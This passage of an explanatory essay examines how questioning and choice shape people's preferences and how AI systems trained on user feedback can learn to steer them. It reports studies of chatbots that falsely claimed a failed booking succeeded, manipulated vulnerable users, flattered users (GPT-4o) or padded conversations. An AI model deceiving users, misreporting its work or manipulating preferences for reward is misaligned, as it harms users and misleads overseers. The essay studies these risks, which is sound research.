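Choosing may change what people want even when nobody deceives them. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the experiment researchers use most often to study this. Participants rank or rate a set of items, choose between two that they placed close together, and then rank or rate them all again. The chosen item usually rises and the rejected one falls. The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions conflict. Someone who picks one of two good paintings gives up the other's advantages, and she can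 ease the discomfort by deciding that the other wasn't so good after all.

*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that this design can produce the same pattern when nobody's preferences change, because a ranking measures preferences imperfectly and a choice provides more information about them. Suppose 100 people all rank painting *a* seventh and painting *b* ninth, but 25 of them prefer *b* and ranked it too low by mistake. Everyone then chooses and re-ranks accurately.

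| Real preference | People | First ranking | Choice | Second ranking | Apparent change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *a* | 75 | *a* 7th, *b* 9th | *a* | *a* 7th, *b* 9th | None |
| *b* | 25 | *a* 7th, *b* 9th | *b* | *b* 7th, *a* 9th | *b* up 2, *a* down 2 |

The standard measure adds the rise of the chosen item to the fall of the rejected one. Here it averages one place per person:

(75 × 0 + 25 × 4) / 100 = 1

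A researcher would conclude that choosing had made people like the chosen painting more, although only the accuracy of the ranking had changed. Dropping the people who chose *b*, as many researchers did, doesn't help if the control group still includes people who would have chosen *b*.

Chen and Risen tested this by having some participants rank the items twice before choosing between them. The item they later chose had already risen between the two rankings, and the choice could not have caused that. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found a mistake in the general theorem Chen and Risen offered to support their argument, but neither the experiment nor the example of the paintings depends on that theorem.

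Better experiments ensure that the choice can't reveal people's existing preferences. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) had people choose between vacation destinations blindly. Afterward, participants still gave higher ratings to the places they believed they had chosen. The second round of the face experiment also avoids the problem, because the experimenter decided which face people thought they had picked.

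Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 studies that had corrected for the flaw, with 2,191 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no evidence of publication bias. An earlier review by Izuma and Murayama (2013), *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, put the average at 0.26. So the effect seems real, although the studies behind the larger estimate had only about 50 participants each and mostly measured what people said about things they would never receive.

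Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested whether choosing a lottery makes people more likely to choose it again, and found no such effect. One of their lotteries paid £4.70 with a probability of 32% and £1.50 otherwise. Some participants first saw it next to an obviously worse lottery and took it, while others saw it next to an obviously better one and rejected it. Everyone then chose between this lottery and a new one that was neither obviously better nor obviously worse. Over eight such rounds, people picked the original lottery an average of 6.05 times if they had taken it earlier and 6.02 times if they had rejected it. The analysis covered 586 people, who knew that one of their choices would determine their pay.

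This is good evidence that merely picking something doesn't make people want it more. But choosing £4.70 over £4.50 at the same odds requires no trade-off, and people don't have to work out what they like to do it. Ruth's choice between her doctor and a sum of money is different, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic leave open whether choices of that kind change preferences. Kanwal and Tran conclude from other research that choosing changes preferences most often when those preferences were already weak or uncertain.

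How long the change lasts is less clear. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which people still gave higher ratings three years later to vacation destinations they had chosen themselves, but not to those a computer had chosen for them. That comparison can't by itself rule out Chen and Risen's explanation, because only a person's own choice contains information about what she likes.

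### Questions that affect what people do

Asking people to predict what they will do can change what they do. In 1980 Steven Sherman reported an experiment in which a caller asked people to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society if someone asked them. Nearly half said yes. When another caller later made the request, 31% agreed to help, compared with 4% of people who had not made a prediction. Psychologists call this the question-behavior effect.

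Later estimates are much smaller. Chantelle Wood and colleagues (2016) combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. Angela Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) included only randomized trials and found an average effect of 0.09, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.13. If half of people would do something without being asked about it, an effect of 0.24 would raise the share to about 61%, and an effect of 0.09 would raise it to about 54%. The lower estimate is the better guide, because small studies with striking results are the most likely to be published. Rodrigues and colleagues also found signs of this publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller still.

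Asking people about their plans may not change what they want. Someone who intends to give blood but keeps forgetting might go because a survey reminded her. An agent that asks only to learn her plans would have affected what she does, but by helping her act on a preference she already had.

### When the questioner is a machine

An AI system can influence people's opinions while helping put them into words. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had a writing assistant whose suggestions favored one side. People could accept the assistant's sentences, and their posts leaned toward its side. In a survey immediately afterward, the writers' own opinions had also moved in that direction.

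The model in that experiment is now very old, but more recent work has had similar results. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with more than 2,500 people, on issues such as the death penalty and standardized testing. Biased suggestions shown while people wrote shifted their attitudes more than a list of similar arguments did. Warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift. This fits the idea that people infer their opinions from what they have just expressed, even if software supplied some of the words.

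Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested open persuasion on a much larger scale. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, most of which had instructions to change their minds. The conversations shifted people's views, and when the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the initial effect remained. But these models were arguing for a position, often with many factual claims, so we can't infer from the results how a neutral interviewer would affect people's views.

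To measure the effect of a neutral interview, researchers need to compare people who had one with similar people who didn't. Park's study of digital twins can't provide this comparison, because every participant talked to the AI interviewer before answering the survey. Talking about their lives and politics may have led some people to form opinions or settle on one side of an issue. Their twins would then be predicting views that the interview had helped create, and would look more accurate than twins of people who had never explained their views.

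### Which preferences are likely to move

The experiments found effects of different sizes, but the preferences that change most easily are usually ones people hold without much confidence. In Strandberg's second experiment, participants rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 for the altered answers they corrected and at 58 for those they accepted. General interest in a subject offers less protection, since people who described themselves as politically engaged were no better at catching altered answers in that experiment or in the Swedish election study.

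The longest effects found in well-controlled studies last from a week to a month, and they shrink by about half or more in that time. They concern political opinions, which people rarely have a reason to test. A card trick probably wouldn't change how someone takes her coffee, because she would notice the mistake the next time she drank a cup. A false belief about which pension policy she supports could last much longer, particularly if the system that introduced it keeps reminding her of it.

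Ruth's trade-off is again the part that asking could change. Questions about the plans are unlikely to make her stop liking her doctor. But suppose the assistant records her choice incorrectly and tells her next year that she preferred plan B. She may agree and even give a true reason, that she wanted the money for medical bills. If the assistant asks again a week later without mentioning the record, she may pick plan B on her own.

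## Why a system that learns from answers may steer them

In that example, the assistant changes Ruth's preference by keeping a wrong record. Training can have a similar effect without any mistake. If developers reward a system according to the answers people give, and the system has some control over the questions, it can get the same increase in reward by learning what people will say or by making certain answers more likely.

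### Two ways to ask about groceries

Suppose an assistant orders groceries for many households and needs to know whether to buy a substitute when an item is out of stock. If it asks, "Should I buy a substitute?", 60% of people say yes. If it asks, "Should I make sure you don't go without?", 90% say yes. Both questions offer the same service. Suppose also that substitutes cause people as much trouble as they save, so neither answer is better for them.

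If the developers reward the assistant for predicting answers, it does best to guess yes every time, and it will be right 60% of the time with the plain wording and 90% with the persuasive one. Having it state probabilities doesn't help. An honest forecast gets these average Brier scores, where lower is better:

Plain wording: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

Persuasive wording: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

The Brier score encourages honest forecasts when the question is fixed. But a forecaster that chooses the question can also improve its score by choosing a wording that makes people's answers easier to predict. A wording that only 10% of people accept would help its score as much as one that 90% accept. If the developers instead count every accepted offer as a satisfied customer, the system scores best with the wording that the most people accept.

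The assistant can learn to steer answers without a plan or any concept of persuasion. If it tries each wording on 50 people, it will get about 30 acceptances with one and 45 with the other, a gap of nearly four standard errors. A learning algorithm that repeats high-scoring wordings will soon use the more persuasive one almost every time. That wording may have scored better because it explains the benefit more clearly or because it makes refusing sound foolish, and the score doesn't show which.

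### When answers become habits

So far the wording has affected only what people say. Suppose the assistant asks again every month. Of 100 people, 60 would say yes to either wording, 10 would say no to either, and 30 would say yes only to the persuasive wording. Each time the assistant uses the persuasive wording, a fifth of the people whose answer still depends on the wording get used to substitutes, and from then on they say yes to either wording.

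| Times asked with the persuasive wording | Would say yes to the plain wording | Would say yes to the persuasive wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 90 |
| 1 | 66 | 90 |
| 3 | 75 | 90 |
| 5 | 80 | 90 |
| 10 | 87 | 90 |

The rate of one fifth is invented. In the experiments on political opinions, the changes faded unless something renewed them, but a monthly question would do that. In the first month, an auditor could expose the effect by comparing the two wordings. After ten months, the same comparison would show a difference of only three points, and the auditor might conclude that the assistant had found out what people want. To detect the effect then, the auditor would need to compare these people with similar people whom the assistant had never asked.

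The habit is a side effect in this example, because the persuasive wording gets 90% whether or not the habit forms. A system that learns over a longer period can also get more total reward by changing people, even if that lowers its reward at first.

### Reward functions that change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this situation mathematically. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. It contains the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward function that scores what happens. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers everything that affects her evaluations, such as her beliefs, emotions and preferences.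 An action can now change both the world and the person:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = the probability of moving to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′ after action a

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same event can get different scores depending on which version of the person judges it. Sometimes one way of acting is best by every version's standards. When no way of acting is, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, because the model doesn't determine what the system should do.

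In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them and scores the first one at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories for H steps earns

−100 + 100 × (H − 1)

This is −100 for one step, 0 for two, and 800 for ten. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's evaluations, each made at the time of the step, will therefore convert him if it has at least three steps, even though he objects at the start.

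The obvious response is to let some other version of Bob do the judging. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing.

| Objective | Which preferences count | Does the system convert Bob? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | Those he has at each moment | Yes, given three steps | Rewards changes that make him easier to please |
| Final | Those he ends up with | Yes, even in one step | Ignores any earlier objection |
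| Initial | Those he starts with | No | Can lock in whatever he starts with |
| Myopic | Those he has now, looking one step ahead | No | Still rewards influence that pays off at once |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | No | Can't help him improve on how he would have developed |
| Constrained real-time | Those he has at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the system | No | Rules out changing him even for the better |
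| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All of them, compared with doing nothing | No | Often allows only doing nothing |

Several familiar methods resemble the objectives in this table. Training a recommender system to maximize clicks over time comes close to the real-time objective. Ordinary RLHF resembles the final one, because annotators judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Training a chatbot for long conversations against a fixed reward model resembles the initial one. Correcting for the gym-goer's impatience, as Evans and colleagues do, privileges the preferences he would have without it.

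A system judged by a person's initial preferences gains nothing by changing the standard it is judged by, but it may still steer the person. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and would convert him back if he lost interest. It can even push people away from their initial preferences. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial preferences will encourage him to become a poet and to remain one, however miserable he is.

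The more cautious objectives can rule out useful help. Suppose a student who dislikes algebra could come to enjoy it, but only with a tutor's help. The constrained objective forbids the tutoring because it changes how her preferences develop. ParetoUD requires every version of the student to consider the tutoring at least as good as no tutoring, so it also forbids the tutoring if she would now rather skip it.

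Shortening the system's planning horizon doesn't solve the problem either. With a horizon of only one or two steps, converting Bob no longer increases the system's reward, but clickbait does, because it raises clicks now and reduces trust later. Only a system with a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid clickbait, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. However, Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change, a system that maximizes real-time reward will bring about the change if its horizon is long enough and the long-run average reward is higher after the change than the system could achieve without it.

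They conclude that each of the eight objectives either rewards influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. They show this with counterexamples, which don't prove that a ninth objective would fail. But another part of their argument makes a purely mathematical solution unlikely. If we keep Bob's numbers but change the story so that the system gets him to take up exercise that he hates at first and later loves, many people would want the system to do it. The two problems are mathematically identical, so whatever makes one kind of influence acceptable and the other not has to come from outside the model.

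In the model, the person also has a definite reward function at every moment. The model can represent framing if we treat a question's wording as an action that changes the person's cognitive state. But before Ruth considers the two health plans, she may have no view of the trade-off between them that could serve as her initial preference.

### Controlling the path

If no version of the person can serve as the judge, one alternative is to limit how the system may change her. Kanwal and Tran call this approach Constructive Alignment. They treat alignment as a control problem, in which the thing to control is the path that a person's preferences take over time. Their model follows the state of the world x, the person's preferences θ, and her beliefs b:

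(x′, θ′, b′) ~ P(· | x, θ, b, a, m)

Here *a* is what the system does and *m* is the interaction structure, meaning how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. Kanwal and Tran separate the two because the system learns its actions, while designers and institutions set the interaction structure. That division easily breaks down, because once the grocery assistant is allowed to choose its own wording, part of *m* becomes part of *a*.

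The system tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | What somebody has to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inner coherence | Immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values don't come into too much conflict | How much conflict to tolerate |
| Reflective endorsement | The person doesn't look back on the path with too much regret | When she looks back, and how much regret to tolerate |
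| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to those she would have had under a baseline | The baseline, the measure of distance and the limit |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind her preferences don't grow | What counts as an error |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open | How to measure her control over her future |

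These conditions would block some kinds of steering that a reward for satisfaction allows. A system that made Bob a conspiracy theorist would probably violate epistemic integrity, even if he ended up delighted. The grocery assistant is harder to catch, because it says nothing false. Reflective endorsement doesn't help, since it relies on the preferences people end up with, and those who have got used to substitutes will look back and approve. Preventing this kind of steering therefore depends mostly on bounded influence.

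Its formula adds up the distance between the person's expected preferences and the baseline over every period. Suppose the algebra tutor raises a student's liking for the subject by 5 points in the first week, and the change lasts a year. The total is 52 × 5 = 260. An advertising campaign that shifts her preferences by 50 points for five weeks totals 250. The budget counts a lasting benefit from teaching as slightly worse than brief, strong pressure. Kanwal and Tran also cap the distance in any one period, and the campaign would exceed that cap, but a student who keeps what she has learned will still eventually exceed any fixed budget.

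Kanwal and Tran leave the limits, the measures and the baseline open. They say that these choices express moral commitments as well as empirical assumptions, but not who should make them. A company that sets its own limits has a reason to make them loose. A regulator could set the same limits for everyone, but people differ in how much influence they welcome. Asking the principal how much influence she would accept seems the most respectful option, but her answer may depend on whether the assistant calls it "learning from experience" or "changing your mind". The proposal is a sketch with no experiments, and it mainly shows which decisions designers are already making when they leave these limits out.

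### Teaching people to answer as the algorithm expects

Designers can also steer answers on purpose, with good intentions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that a reward model can go wrong if it assumes the wrong rule for how people compare things. The usual remedy is to find a better rule, but they tried to get people to follow the rule the algorithm assumed.

Their participants watched pairs of short clips of a vehicle driving around a grid and said which was better. Each move lost a point, a coin gained one, and reaching the goal gained 50. Suppose that in one clip the vehicle makes three moves and picks up a coin but heads away from the goal, while in the other it makes three moves straight toward the goal. Someone who adds up the points within each clip prefers the first, because it scores −2 and the other scores −3, while someone who judges the quality of the driving prefers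 the second. Algorithms can assume that people follow either rule, and the researchers tried three ways of moving people toward each.

| Intervention | People per group | Toward adding up points | Toward judging decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show each clip's score under the rule | 39 to 43 | Answers fit better | Answers fit better |
| Train people to use the rule | 10 | Answers fit better | Answers fit better |
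| Train them, then switch to a new game | 10 | Answers fit better | No clear change |
| Change only the question | 9 | Answers fit slightly better | No significant change |

The control group in the last experiment answered "Which path do you prefer?" The others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a follow-up where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, neither new question significantly increased the fit with its intended rule, and one significantly moved people toward the other rule. The estimates are rough, with 9 or 10 people in each of these groups, but they suggest that designers can't always predict which way a new wording will push people.

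Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their interventions change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. That claim makes sense in this experiment because the researchers set the points, taught them to everyone and tested people's understanding afterward. A person who switches from one rule to the other still knows that a coin is worth a point. Because the researchers know the true rewards, they can also check whether an algorithm that learns from the answers drives well.

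In that check, people whom the researchers had trained to add up points gave answers that fit the assumed rule better, but the algorithm learned to drive well less often from their answers than from those of untrained people. The researchers attribute this to a technical weakness of the rule, which can leave the true rewards undetermined. In most of the other comparisons, better fit went with better driving, but in this one a developer who didn't know the true rewards would have seen only the improved fit.

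Annotators who compare chatbot replies have no points to add up. In the lease example, asking which reply to keep favored the detailed one, and asking which to discard favored the safe one. If a company trained its annotators always to look for faults first, their answers would become more consistent and easier to model. We couldn't say that the training changed only how they expressed their preferences without knowing what they preferred before anyone asked, and some of them may not have had a ranking of the two replies then. The training might also last. In the vehicle experiment, people who had learned to add up points kept using the rule in a new game. If an annotator also starts looking for faults first when she uses chatbots herself, the training has arguably changed what she wants from them.

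### Steering in trained systems

Language models can learn to steer people when developers train them on user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users gave bad ratings when the chatbot told them about the error. It learned to say that it had made the booking, or to talk users out of the trip, which left them no reason to complain about the missing ticket. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

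In another setting, users talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist, and some of them rewarded it for encouraging harmful behavior. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to recognize them from what they had said about themselves, and behaved well with almost everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often detected nothing unusual. Extra safety training and filtering helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The users were language models playing roles the researchers had written, so the results show what training on such feedback can produce but don't measure how often real people give it.

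A milder version happened in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, and began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release because the updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the problem worse. Users who tried the model before release seemed to like it, and most internal tests looked good. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company relied on the users' response and released the update. The update included several changes, so we can't attribute the flattery to the ratings alone.

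Flattery can change the people who receive it. A 2026 study in *Science* found that leading models took users' side in personal conflicts 49% more often than humans did. The Star's *Seeking a sounding board beware the eager to please chatbot* (2026) reports that one conversation with a flattering chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and more convinced they were right. They also liked the replies, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. A developer who trained a model on their ratings would therefore reward the replies that had changed their attitudes.

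Users' ratings of real conversations show the same tension. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her own value judgments, or lead her to hand over actions that depend on her values. The most common severe cases, which concerned beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

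The ratings differed when there were signs of actual harm. Users who regretted sending messages the chatbot wrote for them gave much lower ratings than average, while users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave higher ones. Ratings may therefore discourage influence that people notice and regret while rewarding influence they don't notice. The study can't show how the same users would have rated a different reply, and it covers single conversations rather than following people over time.

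Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 invented prompts, using it to pick the best of up to 32 replies did not change the share of disempowering replies much. This is better than users' raw ratings would suggest, but the reward model still didn't protect against such replies.

Longer-term measures of success may work better than ratings. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, trained a dialogue system using predictions of users' later behavior. In live tests, more users kept coming back, and measures of positive behavior and therapeutic progress also improved. This is evidence that a system can be trained on users' behavior without harming them. But people may return because a system helps them or because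 they have come to depend on it, so the evidence is only as strong as the other measures. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) describes how dialogue systems can prolong conversations with pointless questions when their reward depends on length.

Many developers avoid the issue during training by assuming that the user's preferences are fixed. In *PB-GRPO* (2026), a model learns to work out a simulated user's hidden preference in up to eight rounds of conversation. The preference never changes, so the model can't earn a reward by changing it, but the simulation also can't show how the same conversational style would affect a real person whose preference is still forming.

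Together, these studies cover each part of the process, but none follows real users through all of it. To do that, researchers would have to train a system on people's answers, show that the system changed what those people wanted, and that the change then raised its reward.

### Penalties and baselines

One proposed limit is to subtract a penalty when a system changes people. In 2022 Carroll and other colleagues suggested estimating the shifts in preference that a recommender system causes and penalizing them. For the grocery assistant, the score might be

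score = share of answers predicted − λ × share of people changed

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. After ten months, the persuasive wording has changed 27% of people and scores 0.90 − 0.27λ. If the plain wording changes nobody, it scores 0.60. The penalty then makes the plain wording better once λ is above about 1.1.

But the plain wording may change people too. The 30 people whose answers depend on the wording say no when it is plain, and they could get used to going without. Suppose that each month a fifth of those whose answers still depend on the wording settle on no, just as a fifth would settle on yes under the persuasive wording.

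| What the assistant does for ten months | Settled on yes | Settled on no | Still follow the wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doesn't ask | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Asks with the plain wording | 60 | 37 | 3 |
| Asks with the persuasive wording | 87 | 10 | 3 |

Compared with people it never asked, the assistant has changed 27 out of 100 with either wording, so the penalty is the same for both. The persuasive wording therefore still scores 0.30 higher, whatever the value of λ. If λ is large enough, the assistant scores highest by not asking at all, and then nobody gets to choose. If the developers instead use either the plain or the persuasive wording as the baseline, only the other one counts as steering.

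Doing nothing is also harder to define for an assistant with a job to do. If Ruth's assistant says nothing about the health plans, she will still fill in her employer's enrollment form, and the way other people worded its questions and ordered its options will influence her preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define and recommend more caution where it is. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline for a teaching system might be a human tutor, and point out that leaving someone alone is a poor standard if she is addicted or has grown up with discrimination.

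Another proposal restricts how the system learns. *Reward function learning the value function* discusses a household robot that doesn't yet know whether its owner wants it to cook or wash. Ideally, the robot's learning should be "uninfluenceable", which roughly means that what it learns depends only on facts its actions can't affect. A weaker requirement is that the learning be "unriggable", which means that the robot's choice of actions can't change what it will conclude on average. The grocery assistant fails even the weaker requirement, because it can raise the expected share of yes answers from 60% to 90% by choosing how to ask. The stronger requirement also needs a fact about the person that is settled before the robot asks, and Ruth's trade-off may not be settled by then.

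Developers can still remove the reward for steering without settling on a neutral question. They can choose the wordings themselves, assign them at random, and judge the assistant only on how well it predicts answers to the wording it was given. The assistant then gains nothing in that round by making people agree. To stop it from benefiting in later rounds from habits formed in earlier ones, developers can score it on people it hasn't asked before. They can also leave some people unasked for a while and compare them with everyone else to measure the questions' effects. The questions can still do harm, but the wording is now chosen by people who can explain their choice, rather than by the assistant. Those people will need some idea of what makes one way of forming a preference better than another.

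## Procedures that help people form their preferences

An agent can't ask Ruth about her health plan without influencing her answer, but some ways of asking may help her more than others. Decision analysts, who help people and organizations make complicated choices, have tried to work out which ways help more.

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, took up the problem because American courts and agencies wanted a dollar value for damage to nature, such as the pollution of a lake. The usual method was to ask people how much they would pay to prevent or repair the damage, but Gregory and colleagues thought that most people had no such figure in mind. In an earlier study they cite, two groups compared deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss to society, which was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for the other. The two groups' average ratings were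 nearly the same. Both, for example, rated a death caused by alcohol at about nine tenths of the standard. People apparently had firm views about which deaths were worse but no firm views about the dollar value of a death.

Gregory and colleagues concluded that a survey designer should work like an architect, who builds something, rather than an archaeologist, who uncovers what is already there. If no figure exists beforehand, nobody can judge a survey by whether it found the right one, so they proposed five requirements for judging the procedure instead.

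| Requirement | Problem with asking what people would pay |
| --- | --- |
| Cover every kind of value at stake | People simplify, and overlook some of what they care about |
| Avoid refusals | In one study of air quality, 35% refused or answered zero, though they cared about it |
| Leave out what is irrelevant | The answer may depend on whether people detest the company that caused the damage |
| Separate facts from values | People have to judge the science as well as what matters to them |
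| Ask the right question | It asks the public to pay for damage that the polluter owes |

Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, extended the comparison with architecture by calling for a "building code", guidelines for avoiding common faults in how people construct preferences. They added that the code has to depend on whether the purpose is to predict a decision or to design one. A company predicting which plan Ruth will pick should copy the wording of the enrollment form. An assistant helping her choose should bring up whatever matters to her, even if it isn't on the form.

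### Three values for one doctor

Gregory and colleagues recommend a method with four steps. The analyst lists everything people care about in the decision, has them score the possible outcomes on each item, combines the scores into a total, and then varies the numbers to see whether the conclusion changes. Experts supply the facts, such as how many fish died, and the people affected judge how much those facts matter.

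Ruth's assistant could do a small version of this. It first asks what she wants from a plan, and she mentions her doctor and money for medical bills. When it asks what would annoy her about each plan, she adds paperwork, because plan B would make her submit claims. The assistant then calculates from her records that plan B would leave her $90 a month better off in an ordinary year. She says that the $90 matters three times as much to her as avoiding the paperwork, so avoiding it is worth $30 a month to her. Finally, the assistant asks about her doctor in three ways.

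| Question | Her answer | Implied monthly value of her doctor | Plan A's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How does keeping your doctor compare with $90 a month? | Twice as important | $180 | 180 + 30 − 90 = $120 |
| How does it compare with avoiding paperwork? | Four times as important | $120 | 120 + 30 − 90 = $60 |
| What is the smallest monthly saving that would make you change doctors? | $40 | $40 | 40 + 30 − 90 = −$20 |

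If her doctor matters twice as much as $90, and $90 matters three times as much as paperwork, then her doctor should matter six times as much as paperwork. She said four times as much. Gregory and colleagues recommend many consistency checks like this. The question about savings is a bigger problem, because it favors plan B.

The assistant shows her all three values and asks what she had in mind when she answered. It doesn't average them, because the average would depend on how many questions of each kind it had asked. When she named a dollar figure, she was thinking of routine checkups, which any doctor could do, but when she made the comparisons, she was thinking of the years it took her doctor to understand her migraines. She decides that both matter and settles on a range of $80 to $120.

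Plan A is ahead by $20 at the bottom of that range and by $60 at the top, so she can choose it without settling on an exact figure. If plan B had saved her $130 a month, the same range would have put plan A anywhere from $20 behind to $20 ahead. The assistant would then have had to tell her that her answers did not determine which plan to choose.

Ruth formed this range during the process, and she might have settled on a lower one if the assistant had shown her the $40 answer first. But she has now considered the checkups and the migraines together, which no single question led her to do, and she can see how she reached her answer. Gregory and colleagues claim no more for their own method. They expect it to affect people's values, as every method does, but it leaves a record that others can inspect.

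### Practice and the order of the steps

There is a little evidence that training helps. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* (2013) describes a test of the building code with two managers of oyster habitats. The managers first practiced making trade-offs with values the researchers supplied, then used the method on a familiar decision, and then applied it to the habitats. Their answers appeared free of the prominence effect, which is people's tendency to give extra weight to the most important feature when they choose. Two people are too few to show that the training would work for others.

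A careful method can also introduce biases. In a method called even swaps, a person imagines that two options are equal on one feature, adjusts another feature to compensate, and then ignores the first. Ruth might imagine that plan B also let her keep her doctor, and say how much of its money she would give up for that. The order of the swaps should not matter, but Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016), in *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method*, found that different orders systematically led people to different choices. Small biases accumulated from one swap to the next, partly because people gave extra weight to losses and to whichever feature they were adjusting. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen suggest ways to make these biases cancel out. A simple precaution is to make the swaps in more than one order and check whether the same option wins.

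### Interviews about values

Decision analysis needs a trained analyst and a lot of time. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, gave much of the analyst's work to a language model. Their procedure, Moral Graph Elicitation, elicits values instead of preferences and is meant to help determine how a chatbot should respond to difficult questions. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, because she considers attending to them part of living well. Someone who picks a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second check expresses a value.

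The procedure works like this:

1. A participant reads a question that a user might ask, such as a Christian girl asking what to do about an unwanted pregnancy, and says what the chatbot should consider.
2. GPT-4 interviews the participant. If she answers with a slogan or a rule, it asks about a choice she has made herself, or about someone she admires, and what that person would pay attention to.
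3. The system writes a "values card" with a title and a list of things to attend to, which the participant can ask it to change. It merges cards that express the same value.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and participants say whether that person became wiser. A wiser value should clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it with something else.
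5. Where most participants agree, the system draws an arrow from the old value to the wiser one. The values and arrows form the moral graph.

The system uses PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, to find the best value for a situation. A value's score rises more when it beats a value that has beaten others.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. Half finished within 15 minutes. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, even though one of the three questions was about abortion. Afterward, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value was in a fair position. Among people who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy", and its PageRank position rose as more participants gave judgments.

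These results show that people recognized themselves in what the system wrote. But the researchers asked them soon after the interview, and choice blindness experiments give reason to doubt such approval. One published transcript also shows how much the chatbot contributed. A woman began by calling abortion murder, and the chatbot eventually wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religion. She objected that she could not encourage anyone to follow a false one. The chatbot replied that her card would not guide conversations with all users and asked again, and she accepted it "only with fellow Christians". But the graph is meant to guide a model that many people use.

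The stories raise a similar concern, because GPT-4 writes them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could influence the judgments and that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by showing some participants an equally persuasive story about the opposite change.

### Rules drawn from people's reasons

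*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) also uses the reasons annotators give for their choices, in this case to write a constitution, a list of plain-language principles that developers train a model to follow. In one example, a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two replies politely ask what this means, and the annotator prefers the longer one. The annotator explains that the shorter reply seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the problem in English. A system given only the choice might instead infer that people like detail.

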